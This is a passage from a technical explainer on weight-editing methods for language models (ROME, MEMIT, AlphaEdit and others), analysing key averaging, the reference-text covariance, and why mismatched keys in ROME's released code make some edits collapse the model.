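|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | averaged | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
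| GPT-J | bare | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | averaged | 99.0 | 95.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | bare | 99.7 | 88.7 | 76.3 |

The bare key does slightly better on the edit prompt, as expected, since a prompt whose key is exactly k* receives the whole correction. The averaged key does better on rewordings, by 2 points on GPT-J and 7 on GPT-2 XL. The difference is larger in the new answer's average lead in probability on rewordings, which is 70.9 percentage points with the averaged key and 63.0 with the bare key on GPT-J, and 59.7 and 46.6 on GPT-2 XL.

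The gain may be smaller in ordinary use. Rewordings in CounterFact often begin with a short, unrelated sentence similar to the prefixes, so the test mostly measures sampling error and very little of the shift. The comparison also does not show how many prefixes an editor needs or how long they should be.

When Gupta and colleagues made the 5,000 edits one after another in GPT-J, the averaged key still scored higher than the bare key on generalisation (96.2% to 94.1%) and locality (59.5% to 52.6%). But towards the end of the sequence, the model edited with bare keys did better on unrelated language tasks. The researchers suspect that the random prefixes add noise. On GPT-2 XL the bare key did worse on these tasks, so the results don't consistently favour leaving the prefixes out.

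Short prefixes also take little compute. Fifty prefixes of six tokens, each followed by the four tokens of "The Space Needle", total 500 tokens. MEMIT would process about 30 million tokens to obtain the keys for 10,000 such edits in six layers of GPT-J, and about 3 billion if each prefix were a 1,000-token passage. However, compute alone is a weak reason to leave out long contexts. The passages would be the same for every edit, so an editor could store the model's intermediate states for them and avoid most of the extra work.

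A better argument for generic prefixes is that they don't tie the edit to one setting. If all the prefixes came from customer-service chats, for example, the edit might fail in a document. Generic prefixes are a reasonable default when the setting in which the subject will appear is unknown. If the setting is known, by the same reasoning, it is better to use prefixes that resemble it.

### Averaging over masked views in diffusion models

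Guo and colleagues developed their analysis for an editor of masked diffusion language models, published in October 2026. Such a model fills in masked positions over several steps, not strictly from left to right, and attends to the text on both sides. The key at "le" therefore depends on "is in the city of" as well as the words before the subject.

In LLaDA-8B, one of the two models tested, the first attention layer carries the wording of the relation into the subject tokens. When the subject tokens could attend only to the relation words in that layer, 84% of the layer's causal effect remained. Averaging over prefixes can't remove this influence, because the relation words come after the subject.

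Their editor, Multi-View Edit, averages the key over 20 versions of the edit statement, which they call views. The answer is masked in all of them:

- Eight views have a prefix such as "According to records," or, in one case, no prefix.
- Six have a suffix after the masked answer, such as ", as documented".
- Six also mask part of the relation. Three random patterns hide 40% of its tokens and three hide 70%.

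The editor uses the same hand-written context phrases for every edit. The partly masked views resemble the inputs the model receives while it fills in an answer. The editor records the key at the last subject token in each view and takes a plain average of these keys, as ROME does. It also fits one target value to all the views together.

A second key is used for questions asked in reverse. For the Space Needle edit, the editor would put "Paris" in place of the answer, mask the subject and read the key at "Paris". This key has its own target value and rank-one change.

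To separate the effect of the number of views from that of their content, Guo and colleagues replaced six of the 14 context views with the six that mask part of the relation. The table gives success rates in per cent for LLaDA-8B. BAKE is a test set that includes reverse questions. Edits on it used both a forward and a reverse key, each with the stated number of views.

| Views | Number | CounterFact rewordings | CounterFact locality | BAKE rewordings | BAKE reverse questions |
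|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 14 | 53.7 | 57.1 | 65.5 | 42.0 |
| Context and masked relation | 14 | 66.9 | 71.1 | 82.2 | 63.8 |
| Context and masked relation | 20 | 67.9 | 73.7 | 84.6 | 63.2 |

Changing the content of the context views while keeping their number constant raised all four scores by at least 13 points. Adding six more views then raised three of the scores by 1 to 3 points and slightly lowered the fourth. This is the pattern to expect from the bound when the shift is larger than the sampling error.

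With masked-relation views but no context phrases, success on CounterFact rewordings was 38.2% on LLaDA-8B. Adding prefixes raised it to 49.4%, and adding suffixes as well raised it to 67.9%. On Dream-7B, the figures were 68.2%, 85.4% and 99.2%. Locality fell by 2 to 3 points. Each step changed both the number and the kind of views, so these results don't show which was responsible. In GPT and Llama models, text after the subject doesn't affect the key, so adding suffixes can't improve it.

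Averaging over the subject's tokens, rather than over texts, made the edit worse. On 1,000 held-out BAKE edits to LLaDA-8B, writing at the last subject token scored 82.1% on rewordings, compared with 75.4% for the mean over all subject tokens and 67.6% for the first token.

All these comparisons changed the target value along with the key, because the editor fits the value to the same views. Guo and colleagues also measured the two effects separately, on 1,000 BAKE edits to LLaDA-8B. They call the edit share "trigger strength" and report it at the position in the prompt where it is highest. On rewordings, adding the masked-relation views raised the share from 0.61 to 0.62 and the new answer's average lead in log-probability from 1.5 to 3.3. Nearly all of the improvement on rewordings therefore came from a better target value rather than a better key.

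The key mattered much more for reverse questions. Their share was 0.08 with only a forward key, 0.56 with a reverse key added, and 0.61 with all the views. The share stayed at 0.03 on prompts about other subjects.

If the views had matched the rewordings, the average share would have been close to 1. It was 0.62, so a substantial shift remained even with a prefix set designed for how the model produces text.

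## Computing the covariance from reference text

The edit share depends on the preservation covariance C as well as on the two keys. An editor estimates C from reference text once for each edited layer, before making any edits, and reuses it for every fact. The choice of reference text therefore affects every edit, even though the text is unrelated to the facts being changed.

### From text to matrix

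The editor runs reference text through the unedited model and records the key at every token in the chosen layer. If these keys are k₁ to kₙ, the estimate is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ

Each term is the outer product of a key with itself. For GPT-J, the result is a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, or about 268 million numbers. The calculation is "uncentred" because it doesn't subtract the average key first. This is appropriate because the layer acts on whole keys, so the edit should protect the layer's output for the average key too.

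For ROME, Meng and colleagues drew random articles from the 1 May 2020 Wikipedia snapshot and ran each one through the model, up to its maximum input length. They collected keys at all tokens, including commas and function words, so subject names account for only part of C. They report a sample of 100,000 keys. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues report 100,000 samples of "Wikitext" for GPT-J and 50,000 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

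Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put the original MEMIT sample at about 44 million keys per layer, far more than 100,000. The two figures agree if the 100,000 samples were articles averaging about 440 tokens. However, the ROME paper describes a process that stops at 100,000 keys, which would take only about 230 articles of that length. The name of the corpus is also ambiguous, since WikiText is a curated collection of Wikipedia articles and not a full snapshot. Anyone reproducing C exactly would have to settle both points from the released code.

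Text length matters because a token's key depends on the tokens before it. In a 440-token article, most tokens have a hundred or more tokens before them, while ROME's prefixes put at most ten before the subject. C and k* are therefore estimated with different amounts of preceding text, even though both come from English prose.

C also stays fixed while the model changes. MEMIT recomputes its subject keys after editing each layer, but it uses a C computed before the edits began. An edit to layer 3 changes the keys that reference text produces in layer 4, so the stored C for layer 4 is slightly out of date when MEMIT edits that layer.

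### What the inverse protects

ROME's update is the one that disturbs the layer's output least on the reference text. Over the reference keys, the average of β² is

k*ᵀC⁻¹ · C · C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)² = 1 / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For a GPT-J subject key of average whitened length, the denominator on the right is 16,384. The root-mean-square share is then 1/128, so a typical reference token receives about 0.8% of the correction.

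That figure holds only for text like the reference text. If the keys of some other text have the second-moment matrix D, their average β² is

k*ᵀC⁻¹ · D · C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)²

and nothing in ROME's calculation keeps this small. When C is diagonal, C⁻¹ divides each component of k* by that component's mean square in the reference text. The update therefore relies most on components that are rare there, relative to their size in k*. If one of them is common in chat or code, the edit can spill into those texts.

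Suppose the keys in the Space Needle example had a third component that is almost absent from Wikipedia, with a mean square of 0.01, but common in source code, with a mean square of 1. With C = diag(4, 1, 0.01) and k* = (2, 1, 0.1), the denominator of β is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An unrelated token in a program, with the key (0, 0, 1), has a share of (0.1/0.01)/3 = 3.3, so it gets more than three times the intended correction. If half of the reference text were code and the other two mean squares stayed the same, the third would be 0.505 and the share would drop to 0.10.

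The reference text also affects how well an edit works on prompts about its own subject. Suppose again that keys have two components and that k* = (2, 1). One prompt is about the Space Needle and has the shifted key (2, 0.2), and an unrelated prompt has the key (2, −1). As before, the original answer leads by 3 on both. G is the full correction's effect on the new answer's relative score, and the last column of the table gives the values of G that change the answer to the first prompt but not to the second.

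| Covariance | Share for (2, 0.2) | Share for (2, −1) | Workable G |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | 0.60 | 0.00 | above 5 |
| diag(1, 4) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| diag(2.5, 2.5) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 3.6 to 5 |

With diag(4, 1), the edit depends mainly on the second component, where the two prompts differ. The second corpus gives diag(1, 4), which makes the edit depend mainly on the first component, which the prompts share, so more of the edit reaches the shifted prompt, but nearly all of that correction also reaches the unrelated one. An equal mixture of the two corpora gives diag(2.5, 2.5), and the share of the edit that reaches each prompt falls in between.

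A high share on a shifted prompt is therefore not enough reason to prefer a corpus. An editor who switches from Wikipedia to chat logs would also have to measure unrelated prompts.

### The weight λ in MEMIT

MEMIT's derivation uses the sum of kkᵀ over all keys that the layer already stores. Meng and colleagues replace this sum with λ times the average of kkᵀ over reference text, so λ acts as the assumed number of old associations. They set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX. With the GPT-J setting, a batch of 10,000 new facts has 40% of the total weight in the least-squares problem.

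Higher values protect existing facts but weaken the new ones, and the combined score for efficacy, generalisation and locality was highest at a value of around 10,000.

A larger λ can't make up for text missing from the reference sample, because it strengthens protection in every direction by the same factor. With λ = 15,000, a direction with a mean square of 4 has a weight of 60,000, and one with a mean square of 0.01 has a weight of 150. If λ is increased tenfold, the first weight is still 400 times the second. For a single edit in one layer, a larger λ also reduces every prompt's share in the same proportion, so the ratio between the edited subject's share and an unrelated prompt's share stays the same.

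### How many keys are enough

Computing C from the usual sample is slow. Gupta and colleagues report 36 hours for GPT-J's six layers on one GPU and about 40 hours for Llama 2 7B. They asked how small the sample could be before edits got worse.

Their lower limit comes from a rank argument. The outer product of a key with itself has rank one, so a sum of n such products has rank at most n. A d × d matrix is invertible only if its rank is d. MEMIT inverts λC plus the outer products of the new subject keys. A single new fact adds at most one to the rank, so the reference text must supply at least d − 1 linearly independent keys, which is 6,399 for GPT-2 XL and 16,383 for GPT-J. ROME inverts C alone, so it needs at least d.

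Gupta and colleagues then edited CounterFact facts in three models, using reference samples of one to ten times d. They made 1,000 separate edits for each setting and also edited facts in batches of 16 to 1,024. The table shows locality for the separate edits, in per cent. For a single fact, EMMET is the same as ROME.

| Editor and model | d | 2d | 3d | 4d | 10d | 44 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
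| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 48.3 | 67.1 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 71.1 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 50.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 73.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 51.8 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 67.1 | 60.8 |
| EMMET, GPT-2 XL | 49.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 65.6 |
| EMMET, GPT-J | 50.0 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| EMMET, Llama 2 7B | 50.2 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 59.0 |

With only d keys, efficacy and generalisation were also close to 50% in every row. Guessing would score 50% on CounterFact, and edits this bad have probably damaged the whole model.

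Gupta and colleagues conclude that 2d keys work nearly as well as 44 million for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and they recommend 10d in general. For GPT-J, 10d is about 164,000 keys, or 0.4% of the usual sample. Llama 2 needed more keys than the other models. With few keys and small batches, MEMIT's matrix for Llama 2 could not be inverted until they added a regularisation term, so the MEMIT row for that model doesn't isolate the effect of sample size.

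The claim for 2d holds better for batches than for single edits. With MEMIT on GPT-J, reducing the sample to 2d lowered locality by less than two points at every batch size from 16 up, but by 12.5 points for separate edits. The combined score obscures this loss, partly because of an apparent error. The paper gives the full-sample score for these edits as 86.3, but the harmonic mean of its three columns is 90.9. The 2d score of 85.5 is 94% of the corrected figure, just below the 95% standard that Gupta and colleagues use. Even at 10d, locality was 5.5 points lower than with the full sample.

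Standard theory for estimated covariances predicts this kind of pattern. If the keys were independent and normally distributed, using an estimate from n keys would multiply the average squared share on new text of the same kind by about n/(n − d). This factor is 2 when n = 2d, 1.5 when n = 3d and 1.1 when n = 10d, and it grows without limit as n approaches d. Real keys from neighbouring tokens are not independent, so an editor needs more of them than the formula implies.

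By the same theory, a small sample makes C⁻¹ too large by about the same factor, which affects MEMIT much as lowering λ would. This may be why MEMIT's efficacy on GPT-2 XL fell from 100% with 2d keys to 98.4% with 10d and 97.2% with the full sample.

Sample size also makes the uncertainty about the original settings more important. If the 50,000 samples for GPT-NeoX were single keys, their number would be only about twice the number of components in each key (24,576). Single edits in GPT-J lost a good deal of locality at that ratio.

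None of this shows whether Wikipedia is the right text, because a direction missing from 44 million Wikipedia tokens will also be missing from 164,000 of them. But another text would be quick to try. At the speed Gupta and colleagues report, computing 10d keys for GPT-J's six layers would take about eight minutes, so someone editing the model could compute one C from Wikipedia and another from chat logs or code, then make the same edits with both.

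### Reference text that matches the model's inputs

Guo and colleagues ran a comparison of this type for their editor of diffusion language models, but they changed the form of the text and kept its content. These models normally process partly masked text, while C is usually computed from complete text. They took 100,000 passages of up to 256 tokens from WikiText-103, masked between 15% and 75% of the tokens at random, and collected keys only at the tokens that remained visible. They ran each passage through the model twice with different masks, which gave about 5 million keys per layer.

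They then edited CounterFact facts in LLaDA-8B with three versions of C and kept all other settings the same. The last column gives the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model's top prediction stayed the same. All figures are percentages.

| Source of C | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Unrelated predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no whitening) | 97.2 | 59.6 | 70.9 | 83.4 |
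| Complete text | 97.2 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 88.0 |
| Masked text | 98.1 | 67.9 | 73.7 | 89.9 |

Masked text improved all four scores by one to three points. Generalisation and locality both rose, so the better-matched C did not simply improve one at the expense of the other here. The gain is modest compared with that from using C at all, which raised generalisation by nearly six points.

The row without whitening shows that an edit can work fairly well with no reference text, but badly chosen reference text can give worse results than none. In the example above, the program token with the key (0, 0, 1) would receive 2% of the correction without whitening, but it received 3.3 times the full correction with the Wikipedia covariance.

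### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same statistic to try to rule out changes that affect the reference keys, whereas MEMIT penalises them. As Suresh and Hariharan (2026) explain in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, the method decomposes K₀K₀ᵀ, where the columns of K₀ are the reference keys, into eigenvectors. It keeps only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are practically zero and projects every update onto the space they span. An update restricted to this space, however large, leaves the output for each reference key unchanged.

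The rank argument shows why this can't be exact in practice. If the sample is large enough to make C invertible, C has no zero eigenvalues, so the reference text leaves no direction completely free. AlphaEdit therefore has to treat directions with eigenvalues below a threshold as free. The reference keys still have small components in those directions, so an update can change their outputs.

In the two-component example, if the threshold were 2, the choice of reference text would determine which component AlphaEdit removes. With C = diag(4, 1), AlphaEdit removes the first component and writes the edit entirely through the second. Ignoring its penalty on large updates, the Space Needle prompt receives a share of 0.2 and the unrelated prompt a share of −1. With C = diag(1, 4), the edit goes through the first component and both prompts receive all of it.

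The default threshold in real models is much less strict. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions exceeded it in the Llama-3-8B-Instruct layer they examined, so the projection left most updates almost unchanged. Removing the projection while keeping the penalty on large updates hardly changed efficacy, generalisation or locality over most of the range of penalties they tried. Varying the penalty had a large effect on all three. A stricter threshold improved locality but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation.

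These results suggest that changing the reference text would have little effect on AlphaEdit at its default settings. If the projection does almost nothing, a single edit has a share of about

k*ᵀk′ / (γ + k*ᵀk*)

where γ is the strength of the penalty on large updates. This contains no C at all. For small γ, it gives 0.84 and 0.60 in the example, the same as diag(2.5, 2.5). With a stricter threshold, the choice of text would matter again.

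Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction also shows how little the guarantee covers in practice. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, CounterFact locality fell from 89.5% to 69.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 83.4% to 75.7% on GPT-J. CounterFact's unrelated prompts are about real people, places and organisations, the usual subject matter of an encyclopedia. There is little reason to rely on AlphaEdit to protect chat or code when it fails to protect many of these prompts.

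Suresh and Hariharan also report that large numbers of edits weakened models' refusal behaviour on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe user requests. Poor coverage of such requests in the reference text could contribute, but general damage from thousands of edits explains the result equally well, and they did not vary the reference text.

Yang and colleagues' own editor, FisherEdit, does use different text. It drops the reference keys and penalises a change to each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the model's loss on 1,000 examples from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In a series of CounterFact edits, it generalised better than AlphaEdit on three models:

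| Model | AlphaEdit generalisation | FisherEdit generalisation | AlphaEdit locality | FisherEdit locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90.2 | 90.9 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.2 | 71.1 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 75.8 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 |

Yang and colleagues changed the text, the statistic and the form of the penalty together, so their results don't show whether the exam questions caused the gains. Computing an ordinary C from the keys of the same 1,000 examples would separate the effect of the text from that of the new penalty.

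## Subjects at the start of a prompt, and mixing bare with prefixed keys

In ROME's published formula, every k* is the same averaged key. The code that Meng and colleagues released used the averaged key in some places and the bare key in others, and a single edit to certain subjects ruined the whole model. In 2024, two groups independently traced the failure to this mismatch and fixed it by using one key throughout. This is still the clearest case of a key mismatch causing an edit to fail.

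### The formula in the released code

In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues write out the update that the code performs. If k_b is the bare key, the change to the matrix is

Δ = (v* − Wk_b)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k_b)

The bare key k_b replaces k* in the correction and in one of the two factors of the denominator. Multiplying the update Δ by k_b cancels the denominator and leaves Δk_b = v* − Wk_b. The edited layer therefore returns exactly v* for the bare key, however different that key is from the prefixed ones.

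For any other key k′, the share of the correction is

k*ᵀC⁻¹k′ / k*ᵀC⁻¹k_b = β / β_b

where β is the share that k′ would have under the published formula and β_b is the share that the bare key would have. In effect, the code divides every prompt's share by β_b. If β_b is 0.8, prompts from the prefix set receive 1.25 times the correction on average, and the disturbance to unrelated prompts grows by the same factor.

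The correction uses the bare key because of how the code defines v*. The code searches for one vector that produces the new answer when added to the layer's output on every text in the prefix set. It then sets v* to the layer's output on the bare prompt plus this vector, so v* − Wk_b equals the vector it found.

The trouble starts in the denominator. When k* is on both sides, the denominator is the squared whitened length of a key, which is always positive, but using two different keys makes it a whitened inner product, which can be close to zero or negative.

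In the earlier example, C = diag(4, 1) and k* = (2, 1). If the bare key k_b is (2, −0.98), then k*ᵀC⁻¹k_b is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 2, so β_b is 0.01. The bare prompt still receives the intended correction, but a prompt with the key (2, 1) receives 100 times as much. If the bare key were (2, −1.02), the prompt with the key (2, 1) would receive −100 times the intended correction.

The usual efficacy test can't reveal this problem, because it uses the bare prompt, the one input that is certain to get v*. Over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the mixed code scored 99.9% on efficacy.

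Other software inherited the code. In the 2024 request *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat told EasyEdit's developers that the original code did not match the paper's equation, and they agreed to add a corrected version. Anyone comparing published ROME results therefore needs to know which version produced them.

### Edits that destroy the model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, compared CounterFact facts that make a model collapse after one ROME edit with 1,000 randomly chosen facts that do not. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Before editing, perplexity was 68.8 for GPT-2 XL, 49.0 for GPT-J and 33.2 for Llama 2 7B.

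| Model | Cases | Average norm of numerator | Average size of denominator | Highest perplexity after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | collapse | 168.55 | 0.04 | 26,085 |
| GPT-2 XL | normal | 79.91 | 9.60 | 74.3 |
| GPT-J | collapse | 140.27 | 0.04 | 25,909 |
| GPT-J | normal | 88.69 | 12.78 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | collapse | 4.57 | 0.01 | 10,575 |
| Llama 2 7B | normal | 16.52 | 2.63 | 36.7 |

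The paper's perplexities are not entirely consistent. Its appendix gives a maximum of 179,186 for what appear to be the same GPT-2 XL edits. The edited model is useless at either perplexity. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a model repeats a single word after such an edit.

Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives a rough size for the update. For GPT-2 XL, this is 79.91/9.60 ≈ 8 in a normal case and 168.55/0.04 ≈ 4,200 in a collapse case, about 500 times as large. The smaller denominator accounts for a factor of 240 and the larger numerator for a factor of about two. In Llama 2, the numerator is smaller in the collapse cases, so only the denominator makes the update larger.

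These denominators are far below the 6,400 that k*ᵀC⁻¹k* would average in GPT-2 XL, probably because the code first scales C⁻¹k* to length one. This scaling cancels out of the update. Yang and colleagues report absolute values, so their figures don't show how often the denominator was negative.

The edit share explains why a large update damages text unrelated to the subject. Under the published formula, a typical reference token in GPT-2 XL receives about 1/80 of the correction if the subject key has average whitened length. If prefixed keys are about as large in collapse cases as in normal ones, β_b is roughly 0.04/9.60, or 1/240. The mixed code would then give a typical reference token about three times the full correction, so almost every word in the input would push the model towards the new answer.

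Yang and colleagues tested whether the mixed keys were responsible by replacing the bare key with the averaged key everywhere. They called the result C-ROME, for "consistent". The highest perplexity on the collapse cases fell to 70.7 for GPT-2 XL, 51.8 for GPT-J and 33.2 for Llama 2, all close to the values for the unedited models.

### Why the first token has an unusual key

In almost all the GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse cases, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, so it can attend only to itself. The Space Needle edit is safe because "le" is the fourth token and its key depends on the three before it.

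Yang and colleagues placed random text before the prompt so that these subjects no longer came at the start, and the subjects' keys then resembled ordinary ones. They also found that the first tokens of normal prompts have the same unusual keys as the collapse cases. The cause is therefore the position, not the facts. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, but a direct measurement in GPT-2 XL agrees. In the edited layer, first-token keys were on average 0.578 from their common centre, while later-token keys were 13.9 from theirs. The two groups were similarly spread out up to about layer 8, after which the first-token keys rapidly drew together.

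Work on two related phenomena, massive activations and attention sinks, suggests why different words would end up with nearly the same key. Massive activations are extreme values in a few components of the residual stream at a few tokens. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks in Llama and Qwen models create the extreme values, which persist through the middle layers. Each layer normalises a token's vector before using it. If a few components are enormous, normalisation shrinks all the others towards zero, and the layer receives nearly the same input whatever the word. An MLP key computed from that input would also be nearly constant. Sun and colleagues did not test editing, so the link to ROME's collapse is an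 inference.

Yang and colleagues did not see first-token keys cluster in Llama 2, Mistral or Llama 3, which seems to conflict with this account. A possible explanation is that the input to these models normally starts with a special token. If Yang and colleagues kept that token for this measurement, the words they treated as first tokens were actually in second position.

### Position embeddings and isolation

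The first token differs from later ones in its position number and in having no earlier tokens to attend to. Yang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences by giving subjects at position one the position embedding of position two, and subjects at position two the embedding of position one. For Llama 2, they first removed the special token. The table shows average perplexity after a ROME edit.

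| Model | First token, normal | First token, second position's embedding | Second token, normal | Second token, first position's embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19,878 | 1,398 | 68.8 | 39,715 |
| GPT-J | 28,835 | 26,978 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 67,437 | 72,693 | 33.3 | 2,105 |

In GPT-2 XL, the position embedding contributes to collapse. Giving a second token the first position's embedding was often enough to cause it. The reverse swap reduced the damage by more than 90%, but the best edit with that swap still left perplexity at 1,008, so the position embedding can't be the only cause.

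The first-token swap is uninformative for the other two models, GPT-J and Llama 2. Both use rotary position embeddings, which affect only how strongly tokens attend to one another. A first token attends only to itself, whatever its position number, so the swap can't change its key. The modest changes in perplexity must come from elsewhere, such as the way later tokens attend to the subject. The collapse of some Llama 2 edits when the second token took the first position is harder to explain.

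Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found a stronger effect of position in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Attention to the first token fell to 3% of its normal level when they replaced the first position's embedding with the second's, but stayed at 99.7% when they removed the token's word embedding and kept its position. They traced the signal to the first layer's MLP, which turns the first position's embedding into a vector with three extreme components.

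These results point in the same direction as the GPT-2 XL experiment, though attention to a token and collapse after an edit are different outcomes. Ran-Milo and colleagues also note that attention sinks appear in models without position embeddings. Other architectures must therefore produce sinks in another way, which would explain how GPT-J can have the same problem without GPT-2's position vectors.

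Isolation is the obvious candidate to explain the rest of the effect, but the evidence for it is more limited. Yang and colleagues point to the encoder of T5-3B, where the first token can attend to the words after it and its representation looks ordinary. T5 differs from the GPT models in many other ways, so this comparison is weak.

A footnote in the same paper may be more informative. In the few GPT-J collapse cases with longer subjects, the subjects were names like "Jackson Jackson". The second "Jackson" can attend only to itself and to another copy of nearly the same token, so it receives almost no new information. We would expect this pattern if isolation matters more than position in GPT-J.

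### The beginning-of-text token

The tokenisers of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B add a special token to mark the beginning of a text, so even a one-token subject has a token before it. Yang and colleagues found that these models did not collapse after the edits that made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse. When they removed the special token, all three models collapsed too.

The faulty formula can therefore still cause problems in newer models, because their protection depends on how the editor prepares the input. An editing script that leaves out the token would bring the problem back. A chat template also keeps the subject out of the first position.

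### Llama 2 subjects that end in a full stop

Llama 2 7B collapsed after edits to 21 of the 21,919 CounterFact records, even with the special token in place. All 21 have subjects that end in a full stop. The same edits did almost no harm to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. Among these models, Llama 3 had the largest increase in perplexity, from 41.7 to 44.0. Yang and colleagues left the cause unexplained because the cases are so rare.

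*House of Cards* (2024), a study of massive activations, offers a possible explanation. It shows that Llama 2 7B has extreme values at the first token or at the first full stop in the text, and that the full stop still has them when the special token is present. If the bare prompt begins with a subject such as a company name ending in "Inc.", the last subject token is the first full stop, so its key could be as unusual as a first token's.

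The prefixes may remove this peculiarity. The EasyEdit demo ends each prefix with a full stop, so the first full stop in a prefixed text belongs to the prefix, and the one in the subject is an ordinary token. The bare and averaged keys would then differ for much the same reason as in the GPT models, although the subject isn't at position one.

Nobody appears to have tested this, but if it is right, prefixes without full stops should bring the averaged key closer to the bare one. Llama 2 13B should also survive the 21 edits, since *House of Cards* reports extreme values in that model only at the starting token. The observations of the activations don't fully agree. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding the special token left their positions unchanged in both Llama 2 models, whereas *House of Cards* shows the first word losing these activations.

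### What consistent keys gain and lose

C-ROME prevents the collapse, but it mostly fails to make the edit. Its efficacy on the collapse cases was 5.19% for GPT-2 XL (4 of 77 edits), 30.59% for GPT-J, and 18.65% for Llama 2. Efficacy for normal subjects is typically above 90%.

Both failures occur because β_b, the bare prompt's share of the correction under the published formula, is small. It was roughly 1/240 in the GPT-2 XL collapse cases. The mixed code gives the bare prompt the whole correction by multiplying every other prompt's share by about 240. C-ROME leaves the other shares at their proper size, so the bare prompt receives about 0.4% of the correction and the old answer stays.

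Gupta and colleagues use the name r-ROME for their averaged-key version, which matches C-ROME, and p-ROME for their bare-key version. Comparing both with the mixed code on GPT-J shows how much mixing the keys lowers scores on CounterFact as a whole. All scores are percentages.

| 5,000 edits to GPT-J | Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | mixed | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
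| Separate | r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| Separate | p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| One after another | mixed | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| One after another | r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| One after another | p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

When edits accumulate, a single disastrous one ruins the model for all the others. Gupta and colleagues saw the model collapse every time they ran a long sequence of edits with the mixed code, but not with either of the consistent versions.

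With separate edits, the mixed code still loses about five points of locality. A likely reason is that β_b is somewhat below 1 for many ordinary subjects, so the mixed code disturbs unrelated prompts more than it should. Collapse cases are too rare to explain the loss, since the percentages that Yang and colleagues report for GPT-J are consistent with 85 such cases, about 0.4% of CounterFact. The loss was much smaller on GPT-2 XL, where locality was 75.8% with the mixed code and 76.4% with r-ROME.

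r-ROME's weakness on subjects at position one also barely affects average scores. If r-ROME failed on most of the 85 GPT-J facts, overall efficacy would fall by only about 0.3 points. The observed drop from the mixed code was 0.2 points.

By construction, p-ROME gives the full correction to the bare prompt, so it should handle these subjects better when they start the text. But the edit would then use a key that hardly resembles the subject's key anywhere else, so it would have little effect when other text precedes the subject. If first tokens in GPT-J have nearly identical keys, as they do in GPT-2 XL, a correction written for one of them would also apply to the first token of almost any text. Gupta and colleagues don't report results for these subjects separately, so it isn't clear how much harm this does.

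### Adding an editing prefix at test time

To fix this, Yang and colleagues keep C-ROME and change the prompt. When a prompt begins with one of the problematic subjects, they prepend a random text from the prefix set, which moves the test-time key towards the averaged key.

| Model | Efficacy, no prefix | Efficacy, with prefix | Generalisation, no prefix | Generalisation, with prefix | Generalisation, other facts |
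|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.19 | 100 | 14.29 | 16.88 | 41.88 |
| GPT-J | 30.59 | 100 | 30.77 | 32.94 | 50.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.65 | 91.27 | 12.70 | 29.37 | 46.73 |

The jump in efficacy is strong evidence that the key was the problem, because the weights and the question are the same in both conditions and the added text is unrelated to the fact. But this is the most favourable test possible, since the prefix is one the editor used to compute the key. Efficacy could well be lower with new prefixes.

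Generalisation hardly improved on the two GPT models, perhaps partly because many CounterFact rewordings already have text before the subject, so another prefix adds little. This would also explain why C-ROME did better on rewordings than on the edit prompt itself in GPT-2 XL, the reverse of the usual order.

The scores look especially low because Yang and colleagues appear to use a stricter test than the usual comparison of two probabilities. Even for the other CounterFact facts, C-ROME generalised to only 41.88% of rewordings on GPT-2 XL, while Gupta and colleagues measured 95.8% for r-ROME, which uses the same formula. The fairer comparison is therefore between 16.88% and 41.88%, which is still a large gap that a missing prefix can't explain.

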